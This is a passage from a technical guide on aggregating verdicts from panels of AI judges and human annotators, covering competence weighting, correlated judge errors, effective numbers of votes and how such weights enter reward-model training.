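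They also show how to calculate confidence intervals for the scores. In simulations where judges differed in slope, intervals that ignored the differences missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed while the errors from treating all judges alike remained. Collecting more data can therefore make a developer more confident in a wrong ranking.

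Weighting helped most when there were many bad judges. Xu and colleagues combined six low-quality AI judges with two high-quality ones and compared the resulting ranking of models with a reference ranking. The correlation was 0.832 with equal slopes and 0.921 with estimated slopes. This comparison favors their method, because the reference ranking came from the same weighted model fitted to all the data.

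A test on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, provides independent evidence. With ten AI judges, the weighted ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.996 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges had equal slopes. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, and both intervals ran from about 0.5 to 0.9.

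### Rating scales with few items

Dawid-Skene treats ratings from 1 to 5 as five unrelated categories, so a judge who gives a 4 instead of a 5 has made the same kind of error as one who gives a 1. It also needs a table of 25 cells for each judge, which takes a lot of data to fill.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) assumes instead that each item has a position on a single scale of quality. Each judge has a slope, which shows how closely her ratings follow quality, and four thresholds, which show how good an item must be before she is likely to give it at least a 2, 3, 4 or 5. A harsh judge may give a 4 only to items well above average, while a lenient one gives a 4 to items slightly below average. The model can then treat the harsh judge's 4 as evidence of higher quality. It needs five figures per judge instead of 25, and it shrinks the slopes of uninformative judges toward zero. A judge's influence depends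 roughly on the square of her slope, so doubling the slope makes her ratings count about four times as much.

Ahn compared the methods on summaries (SummEval), replies in conversations (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models. The table shows how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings. For the rows with 50 items, Ahn fitted every method to 50 random subsets and averaged the results.

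| Items | Simple average | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| 50 summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.550 |
| 360 replies | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| 50 replies | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| 50 translations | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.409 |

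With all 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene was 0.034 ahead of the simple average and almost level with AGORA. With 50 summaries, its lead over the average fell to 0.003, and with 50 translations it did slightly worse than the average. Dawid-Skene did worse on the small samples because it had few ratings for each cell of its confusion tables. With 50 summaries, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% for the full set. AGORA kept most of its lead over the average because it uses every rating to estimate the same few parameters.

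AGORA has the highest figure in every row, but some of its leads are very small. Using a better judge can matter more than using a better method to combine judges. Gemma-4-31B, which was not on this panel, by itself had a correlation of 0.566 on the full set of summaries, higher than any figure in the table for that dataset. Combining judges still helped when they were all good. On a panel of the five judges that best matched human ratings in a separate sample, AGORA beat Gemma alone by 0.015 to 0.046.

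### Weaver and the value of a few labels

A developer who can get a few known answers can use them alongside agreement between judges to estimate competence. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this with Weaver, a method for choosing the best of many answers to the same question. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and AI judges assessed them.

Weaver first converts each judge's scores into "correct" or "incorrect" verdicts. It drops judges that give nearly everything the same verdict, unless that could plausibly be right given how common correct answers are. It then extends the three-judge calculation to the whole panel. Each judge has one accuracy for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and Weaver looks for the values that most closely reproduce how often each pair of judges gave each combination of verdicts. Finally, it picks the answer with the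 highest probability of being correct.

Weaver uses known answers for about 1% of the questions, or five to ten questions per test, to estimate the share of answers that are correct and to set the cutoffs for converting scores into verdicts. Across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, it picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for taking the most common of the 100 answers to each question and 69.1% for averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models.

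Weaver's 15.5-point lead over choosing the most common answer is not all due to weighting, because choosing the most common answer doesn't use the 33 judges. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave Weaver and plain averaging the same judges, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points, although they used the true answers to choose some of those sets of judges. The headline figure may also depend on using more than 1% of the labels. In another of the paper's comparisons, Weaver averaged 84.5% with 1% of the labels and 87.5% with 5%.

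In another comparison, Weaver's score rose from 79.4% to 85.2% when it dropped judges that almost always output "correct" or almost always output "incorrect". Such judges make it harder to estimate every judge's accuracy, so they can make the combined judgment worse even if their own weights end up small.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report results that indicate how much better weighting could get, though no developer could obtain them in practice because they require the true answers to the test questions. Weights fitted to those answers beat plain averaging by 7.8 points on average and by up to 11.2. Sorting questions by their true difficulty and tuning the cutoffs for each judge raised Weaver's own average from 87.7% to 89.0%. When the researchers fitted the weights by ordinary regression on only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. A small set of labels is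 therefore not enough to estimate 33 weights directly, but it can be enough to support estimates based on agreement.

### When agreement is a useful guide

Estimated weights help most when the judges differ a lot in skill, and a developer can check for this before paying for any labels. Ahn calculates each judge's average correlation with the others, then divides the spread of those averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels of five judges, this ratio correlated with AGORA's advantage over a simple average at 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on conversations. When Ahn added up to eight fake judges who gave random ratings, the simple average's score on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. But on a panel of 14 real judges with fairly similar skill, AGORA scored 0.577 and the simple average 0.572, so a developer with such a panel could use the simple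 average and lose almost nothing.

A high ratio shows that some judges disagree with the rest more than others do, but not that they are wrong. If the three uninformed annotators in the South African example chose the short, direct answer to every question about politics, they would agree with one another, and a latent-truth model would give them more weight than the two who knew the answers. Gold items can reveal this error. The developer can also hold the gold answers fixed in the model's expectation step, so that judges who get them right gain weight even when outnumbered.

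The number of shared items matters as much as the mix of judges. If each item goes to one annotator, as in most of the data for InstructGPT, a Dawid-Skene model can't estimate competence from agreement because there is none to measure. The pairwise models need less overlap because scores link different comparisons, but they still need several judges to compare the same outputs. Weights from agreement are also less reliable with small panels. In the experiments by Rozza and colleagues, they beat equal weights on 79% of panels of three models, 98% of panels of five and all panels of seven. With three judges and a few dozen items, equal weights or a simple model with strong shrinkage would be safer than full confusion tables.

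None of these models can detect that a question has no single right answer. They will still estimate a "true" answer, usually the larger group's, and count the other group's opinions as errors. More data would only make these estimates more confident.

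## Test whether the judges make the same mistakes

The log-odds formula treats each vote as independent evidence, and latent-truth models treat agreement as a sign of skill. Both can give badly wrong results when judges make the same mistakes, because one mistake then counts several times.

### A copied judge

Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and judge B 80%, and their errors are independent. A developer adds a third judge, C, without knowing that it is a copy of B, perhaps the same model under another name. A agrees with both B and C on 74% of questions, and B and C always agree with each other.

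The three-judge calculation from the previous section doubles each agreement rate and subtracts 1, which gives 0.48 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. For A, d² is 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.2304, so d is 0.48 and A's estimated competence is 74%. For B and C, d² is 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1, so their estimated competence is 100%. The two copies, B and C, would therefore decide every verdict, and the panel would be right 80% of the time, even though A alone is right 90% of the time.

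Gold items would correct the competence estimates, but the panel would still reach the same verdicts. With accurate estimates, A has a weight of 2.197 and B and C have 1.386 each, so the copies still outvote A by 2.773 to 2.197. The developer also has to know that B and C are a single source of evidence and should share one weight of 1.386. With that shared weight, A wins every disagreement, and the panel is right 90% of the time.

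The votes alone could not reveal the problem, because the three judges would produce exactly the same pattern of votes if B and C were perfect and A were right 74% of the time. A few dozen gold items would reveal it, because B and C would both get the same items wrong, about one in five.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Real judges are rarely exact copies, so developers need to measure how far their mistakes overlap. For each judge, the developer records 1 for every gold item the judge got wrong and 0 for every one it got right. The error correlation r between two judges is the ordinary correlation between their records. It is 0 if knowing that one judge erred doesn't help to predict whether the other did, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 4% of items if r is 0, and on about 10% if r is 0.39.

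The effective number of votes converts the average correlation into a number of independent judges. If k judges' errors all have the same variance σ² and the same correlation r, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average for n independent judges has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Mean error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 30 judges | Upper limit (1/r) |
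|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from nine judges to thirty adds about a quarter of a vote.

The formula describes a panel with equal weights. In the copied-judge example, the three correlations are 0, 0 and 1, which average one-third, so the formula gives 1.8 votes. This is less than two, even though the panel contains two independent judges, because equal weighting counts B twice and wastes some of their information. The figure doesn't determine how often the panel is right, which depends on the judges' competence and on which items they get wrong together.

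### A panel of nine AI judges

Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

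Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. The simulation drew each judge's vote separately, using that judge's error rates on items of similar difficulty, and took the majority vote. Kohli repeated the study on SNLI, a similar test; AlphaNLI, where judges choose the better of two explanations; and RewardBench, where they choose the better of two AI answers.

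| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel scored 22 points lower than independent judges would have by voting. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

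The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests and nearly matched it on the fourth. Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge, so a developer without any correct answers to check against could not have known which one to pick. Still, the 6.5-point gap on SNLI is too large to be explained by luck in choosing the best of nine judges.

Ambiguity explains some of the overlap in the judges' errors, but far from all of it. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, and 36 of the 51 unanimous failures came from the most disputed third, so many of these "errors" may be only minority opinions. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Ambiguity is also an unlikely explanation for shared errors on RewardBench, which has definite correct answers.

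Obvious remedies did little. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and using only the best judge from each company lowered it to 1.93. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dropping a single judge raised accuracy in six of the nine possible cases.

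Reweighting brought little reliable improvement either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers, and also tried the Dawid-Skene model, which doesn't need known answers. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting on any test. Dawid-Skene had the largest gain, 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, but it lost 1.3 points on MNLI. Weighting by accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other tests. Kohli also set weights from the correlations between the judges' errors, again using known answers. This closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, a gain of 1.4 points, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

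The gains were small partly because the judges on MNLI were similar in skill, and not only because they made the same mistakes. Their accuracies ran from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the formula for three possible answers gives them weights between 1.29 and 1.63. The four largest weights add up to 6.08 and the five smallest to 6.77, so no four judges could outvote the other five, and no three could outvote any four. Ideal weights for independent judges could therefore have changed the result only on the 11 tied items.

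The judges differed more in skill on some of the other tests, but Kohli's accuracy weights were proportional to accuracy instead of its log-odds. On a two-answer question, that gives a judge with 90% accuracy only 1.3 times the weight of a judge with 70% accuracy, while the log-odds formula would give 2.6 times. The 11% limit applies only to these accuracy weights and Dawid-Skene, so other weights might do better. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but fixed weights can't show which judge to believe on each item.

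### Newer and stronger panels

Better models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6, on the same three language tests and got 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. By the formula, these figures imply mean correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 on Kohli's panel. The newer panel includes several versions from most of its companies, so this is not a clean test of whether newer models make more similar mistakes.

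The count also depends on the panel's purpose. If the aim is to reproduce how people's opinions divide, the panel should be compared with a small random sample of people. Li and colleagues found that the split among all 32 models matched the split among 100 people about as closely as the answers of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. They project that doubling the panel to 64 similar models would add the equivalent of at most about 0.12 of a person.

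Other panels have done somewhat better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a mean correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which gives about 3.5 effective votes. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. Shared errors can also distort comparisons of two AI systems. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system was significantly better when the analysis assumed that the judges' errors were independent, but not when it allowed for shared errors.

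*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that stronger models share more errors. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which is different from error correlation. On the first leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, where questions usually have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

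Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard. There, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when the models shared a company. Part of the link with accuracy may come from the questions, since strong models probably make most of their remaining errors on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Either way, a developer who picks judges by accuracy will tend to pick judges that make the same mistakes.

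Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company to grade the other models. Each one overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when it would have answered differently. If a developer lets an AI model write the gold answers, judges who share that model's mistakes would therefore score higher and get more weight.

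### Why a 2024 panel beat GPT-4

These results seem to contradict Verga and colleagues, whose panel of three small models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did. The main difference is the baseline. Kohli compared the panel with its own best member, while Verga and colleagues compared theirs mainly with a larger, more expensive model outside the panel.

GPT-4 was a poor judge of whether an answer matched a reference answer. On two of three sets of questions, each member of the panel did better.

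| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Whole panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The figures show agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa). The panel was never more than 0.014 ahead of its best member. On Natural Questions, most of its lead over GPT-4 came from better individual judges for that task. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725, so the prompt also explains much of the gap.

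The panel still had advantages. It cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4, and its ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.883 for its best members. The difference between its scores and human scores was also more consistent across the systems being tested. On one test, the standard deviation of that difference was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Combining judges from different companies can cancel out each judge's bias toward its own outputs, even when it doesn't reduce the mistakes they share. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best can also use a panel to avoid relying on the worst.

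In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel that took the median of several judges' scores was clearly better than the best single judge on any test. The study also looked at 83 cases in which one judge, a model called Jev, was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer. Some of the labels treated as correct may be wrong, but a vote among these judges would not have exposed errors in either Jev's answers or the labels.

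### Methods that allow for dependence

If a developer can't find independent judges, a better statistical model might at least stop the panel from counting the same mistake several times. Several recent methods attempt this, mostly without known answers to check the judges against. As the copied judge shows, it isn't always possible to tell shared mistakes from shared knowledge using votes alone, so each method has to add an assumption.

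An Ising model adds a number for each pair of judges, called a coupling. For questions with the same true answer, the coupling shows how much more often the two judges vote "yes" together than their separate habits would predict. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that if the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the ideal rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the couplings.

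If the couplings differ, the ideal rule must also account for which judges agree. For example, several AI judges might flag any text that mentions weapons, including harmless history essays. They would then tend to make the same mistakes on harmless texts, so their agreement that a text is harmful would be weaker evidence than their individual records suggest. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in some such cases, the error rate of a method that assumes independence stays above a fixed level however many judges the developer adds, while the ideal rule's error rate falls toward zero.

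They tested six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Equal votes | Weights assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

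These gains of seven or eight points over ordinary weights are much larger than anything Kohli found, so reweighting can sometimes help. But the comparison leaves out the best single judge, and the method needs a lot of data. With six judges, the fullest version has 21 numbers to estimate for each of the two possible answers, or 42 in total, and with 32 judges the total would be 1,056. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabeled items, and they recommend checking for leftover correlation before using the method.

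CARE instead looks for hidden influences that affect many judges' scores at once. One should be the output's quality, but others might be its length or style, which can sway judges without making the output better. The method estimates these influences from how the scores vary together, identifies which one is quality, and gives more weight to judges whose scores respond more strongly to quality.

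*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 11 to 20 small models as judges on 12 datasets. In the headline result, on the UltraFeedback dataset, CARE's error was 26.8% lower than majority voting's. A simple average was already much better than majority voting there, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the simple average's. Across the six tests that used numerical scores, CARE's error was 17% lower than the simple average's.

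CARE's weakness is how it identifies quality. By default, CARE treats whichever influence moves the judges' scores together most strongly as quality, but this influence could be length if all the judges favor long answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few human-rated items to identify quality when the default assumption may fail. Performance also depends on the version of CARE used. On one set of human preferences, a version for yes-or-no data scored 69.5%, compared with 62.6% for majority voting and 54.3% for the version for numerical scores.

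Inverse surprising popularity, a method from Ai and colleagues, uses how often each pair of judges agree. It predicts how many votes each answer would have received if the other judges had answered differently, then picks the answer whose actual votes most exceed the prediction. With four fairly strong models, including GPT-4o, it beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.1 points. A related method, which estimates the judges' accuracies from the same data and converts them into ideal weights, gained 0.5 to 1.5 points.

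Inverse surprising popularity uses correlations, but it is mainly a way to detect skill, and the main theory behind it assumes independent errors. It doesn't solve the copied-judge problem. If A says "yes" and the two copies say "no", the method predicts 2 votes for "yes" and 1 for "no". "No" actually gets 2 votes, more than predicted, so the method chooses the copies' answer.

The most direct remedy is to make related judges share one vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) gives each member of a group of m related models 1/m of a vote. It then refines these weights with a form of belief propagation that alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each model's reliability, much as Dawid-Skene does. The groups can come from a list of which models share a base model, or from how often models give the same answer.

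She tested 13 AI agents built on five small base models. The six versions of Llama 3.2 were right 43–49% of the time on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the four versions of Qwen 2.5 were right 76–83% of the time. She also ran the other methods on the same answers, but used a simplified substitute for the Ising model because that model handles only two-answer questions.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
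|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 50.0% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Ising substitute | 62.0% | 59.3% | 85.1% |
| CARE | 58.0% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 63.9% | 52.6% | 85.3% |
| Shared votes with belief propagation | 71.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen with known answers | 82.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

On MMLU, Dawid-Skene repeated the mistake from the copied-judge example on a larger scale. It ranked the Llama group most reliable because its members agreed so often, and it gave the same answer as that group on 98.8% of questions. Sharing votes within each group raised accuracy by nine points over majority voting. Nearly all of the gain came from the sharing, since one round of voting with shared votes scored 71.7%.

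The same method lost six points on TruthfulQA, though this could be chance. When Berti-Equille tried hundreds of smaller panels, the result depended on whether the largest group was the most accurate. On MMLU, sharing votes helped in 98% of random panels where it was not, typically by ten points, and hurt in 84% of those where it was, typically by three. Sharing votes hurts in the second case because it removes the extra weight that a strong model gets by accident when the panel includes several copies of it. She found no way to tell the two cases apart without known answers.

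CARE had trouble with copies because its published software could not handle agents that gave identical answers. The software failed on most of the splits until Berti-Equille adjusted the calculation slightly.

Labels helped far more than any of these methods. Picking the agent that did best on just 20 labeled questions gave 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for shared votes, and beat every combination method she tested on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. These agents were very unequal and were answering questions instead of judging outputs, so 20 labels would not be enough to choose between nine judges as similar as Kohli's.

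### Large gains on uneven panels, small gains on even ones

Earlier sections described gains of four to nine points from weighting, but Kohli gained less than one point from accuracy weights and Dawid-Skene. The size of the gain depends mainly on how much the judges differ. Ai and colleagues tried 16 combinations of strong and weak models, and their methods beat majority voting by about half a point to 14.2 points. The gain was at the low end of that range for the four strongest models.

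Weighting helps mostly by keeping weak judges from outvoting strong ones, so it helps little when the judges are about equally competent. Weak judges do more damage when they make the same mistakes, as the six Llama agents did, so reducing their weight helps more. Shared mistakes among the strong judges limit how much the panel can improve on its best member, because those judges can't correct one another.

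This explains why a large gain over majority voting often comes with little or no gain over the best judge, as with the panels in the section on gold items. When Ai and colleagues combined their four strongest models, the result beat the best one by about half a point on two datasets but fell 0.7 points short of it on MMLU. Rozza and colleagues' arithmetic problems are an exception, because other models could make up for the best one's weaknesses. A developer should therefore look for judges with different weaknesses, and compare the panel with its best member as well as with an equal vote.

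### How to check a panel

A developer can test for shared mistakes with the gold items she already uses to measure competence.

1. Collect at least 200 to 300 gold items, including hard ones. Kohli's estimates settled down at about that number, but those judges were wrong on roughly a third of the items. Judges who are right 95% of the time make only 15 mistakes on 300 items, so measuring their overlap takes many more.
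2. Calculate the error correlation for every pair of judges, the mean correlation and the effective number of votes. Repeat this within groups of easy and hard items, because difficulty alone makes judges fail together.
3. Count how often the panel is wrong when it is unanimous.
4. Choose the best single judge and fit any weights on half the items. Use the other half to compare that judge with an equal vote, a weighted vote and a vote that treats closely related judges as one.

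Kohli suggests caution if the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges. This is a strict standard for large panels. Three judges fail it if their mean correlation is above 0.5, but nine fail it if it is above 0.125. Every large panel in this section would fail. The comparison on held-out items is a better basis for deciding what to do.

If one pair of judges is much more correlated than the other pairs, the developer can drop one of the two or let them share a vote, provided accuracy on the held-out items doesn't fall. If the best single judge does as well as the panel, the developer can save money by using that judge alone, unless it is scoring its own company's models. If the strongest judges make many of the same mistakes, replacing one or two with weaker but different judges can help. Li and colleagues found swaps that helped on every dataset they tried, but they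 measured the gains on the same items they used to find the swaps, which overstates the benefit.

If all the judges fail on the same items, more AI judges won't help much, so the developer needs another kind of evidence. Running code, looking up a source or asking a specialist can catch a mistake that every model makes. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes one way to decide when such a check is worthwhile. It tests how often a panel jointly accepts factual claims that the researchers have deliberately corrupted, and sends the riskier "accept" verdicts to be checked against sources.

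Adding human annotators helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. When annotators disagree with the gold answers on the same items, they may share either a misunderstanding or a social viewpoint, and the developer should find out which before reducing their weight.

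Whichever panel she keeps, the developer should base her confidence in its verdicts on how often they have been right on gold items. If unanimous verdicts are wrong 9% of the time on those items, she should treat a unanimous verdict as about 91% likely to be right, even if the log-odds formula gives 99.99%. When the panel compares two AI systems, the margin of error should also account for the judges' shared mistakes. For ten judges with 3.5 effective votes, the part of the margin that comes from their own errors is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be for ten independent judges.

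## Apply the weights in training on human and AI preferences

A developer who has estimated each judge's competence can either combine the verdicts on each item before training, or keep every verdict and change how training treats each judge. The two methods can produce quite different reward models from the same verdicts and estimates.

### Four ways to train on one disagreement

Suppose three judges compare outputs A and B, and their errors are independent. One judge, who is right 90% of the time, prefers A. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, prefer B.

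Most reward models use the formula from the first section, known as the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A's lead is its score minus B's, the formula is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−lead)

Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so only the differences between scores matter. The logistic function converts A's lead over B into the probability that judges prefer A. Its inverse is the log-odds formula, so when judges prefer A with probability p, the best-fitting lead is log(p/(1 − p)), or 1.39 for 80%.

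The simplest option is to combine the votes into one label. A majority vote gives B, while ideal weights give A, by 2.197 to 0.811. Training treats either label as certain, so widening the gap between the winner's learned score and the loser's always improves the fit to this pair. Only the other comparisons and the limits on training stop the gap from growing.

The developer can also combine the votes into a probability. A plain average of the votes gives A a probability of one third. Ideal weighting multiplies the odds, which gives 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favor of A, or 80%. Training then aims for a lead of 1.39. The probability that A is better doesn't show how much better A is. If the judges were almost certain that A was very slightly better, the method would still give A a large lead.

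A third option keeps the verdicts separate and multiplies each judge's loss by a weight. Training tries to minimize the loss, which for each verdict is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave that verdict. With weights of 2.197 for the best judge and 0.405 for each of the others, A has 73% of the total weight, and the best-fitting lead is 1.00. Bayes' rule gives A 80% because it multiplies the odds, whereas loss weights average the votes. Weights proportional to accuracy (0.9, 0.6 and 0.6) would give A only 43%, and B would win.

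Finally, the developer can give each judge a slope, which multiplies the lead in the formula, as Qian and colleagues did with AI judges. If the true lead is either +1 or −1, a judge's slope equals her log-odds weight, so the table uses the same numbers for slopes and weights.

| Method | Target for A | Best-fitting lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0% | Negative, without limit |
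| Label from ideal weights | 100% | Positive, without limit |
| Plain average of votes | 33% | −0.69 |
| Probability from ideal weights | 80% | +1.39 |
| Loss weights of 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405 | 73% | +1.00 |
| Slopes of 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405 | Differs by judge | +0.61 |

The first two options need several verdicts on the same item. When each item has only one verdict, as in most of the data for InstructGPT, the developer has to choose between loss weights and slopes.

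### Why a slope is not a loss weight

Suppose one annotator compares many pairs like A and B, and prefers the output like A 80% of the time. The best-fitting lead is 1.39. If the developer doubles the annotator's loss weight, the loss doubles for every possible lead, so the lead with the lowest loss is still 1.39. If she gives the annotator a slope of 2 instead, 2 × lead has to equal 1.39, so the best lead falls to 0.69. A slope of 0.5 would raise it to 2.77.

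So a loss weight determines how much an annotator counts against other annotators, and a slope determines what her choices imply about the scores. (In practice a loss weight can have some effect on one annotator alone, because developers often stop training early or penalize large scores.)

The difference matters when annotators work on different topics. Suppose a careful annotator picks the better programming answer 90% of the time, a careless one picks the better history answer 60% of the time, and the better answers are better by the same amount in both subjects. Standard training gives the better answers a lead of 2.20 in programming but only 0.41 in history. Reducing the careless annotator's loss weight doesn't help, because nobody else labeled the history answers and 0.41 remains the best fit. Giving her a slope of 0.18 and the careful annotator a slope of 1 makes both leads about 2.20.

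But the developer can't learn those slopes from these data, since the history pairs might be closer calls. She needs some comparisons that link the two annotators. Xu and colleagues prove that even then she can learn the slopes only relative to each other, because doubling every slope and halving every score gives the same probabilities. Developers therefore have to fix the scale themselves, for example by setting the average slope to 1.

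*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that a slope of zero means random labels and an infinite slope means perfect ones. Any slope in between implies that mistakes become rare when one output is far better, which fits an annotator with imprecise judgment but not one who sometimes clicks without reading. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative model, in which an annotator reports the opposite of her preference at a fixed rate. With a lead of 10, an annotator with a slope of 0.5 picks the better output 99.3% of the time, while one who reverses 10% of her answers picks it only 90% of the time.

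Hosseini and colleagues learn the slopes and the reward model together. They allow negative slopes, so training reverses the verdicts of an annotator who is consistently wrong. All the scores start at zero, which gives every annotator equal influence at first. The majority of annotators therefore sets the direction of the scores, and the slopes then separate those who agree with the majority from those who don't. In artificial tests where reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. If the adversaries were in the majority, it could learn the reverse of the intended reward and flip the reliable annotators' verdicts instead. The main experiments used simulated control tasks, so they don't show how well negative slopes would work for language models.

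One slope per annotator may still be too crude. Liu and colleagues describe models in which the slope varies with the type of prompt, so a programmer can have a steep slope on code and a shallow one on medicine. This leaves fewer comparisons for estimating each slope. *PEBS* (2026) addresses this by shrinking each annotator's calibration, much as a developer can shrink competence estimates based on few gold items.

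### An experiment with reliability weights

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of these ideas on language models. Its method, RGPO, estimates how reliable the annotators are and uses the estimates first to choose labels and then to set loss weights.

1. It converts every verdict to "A", "B" or "tie" and fits a Dawid-Skene model. An annotator's reliability is her average accuracy across the three answers.
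2. It labels each pair with the most probable answer and drops the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie.
3. For each remaining pair, it adds up the reliability of the annotators on each side and measures how evenly that total divides. Pairs with lopsided support get larger loss weights.

The third step weights each pair, not each annotator, and it makes less difference than one might expect. With its scaling setting at 1, the loss weight is about 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an even split. The step also uses reliability itself instead of log-odds. If the three judges above had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, step 3 would calculate a 43–57 split and give the pair a weight of 0.51, close to the minimum, even if step 2 had confidently labeled it A.

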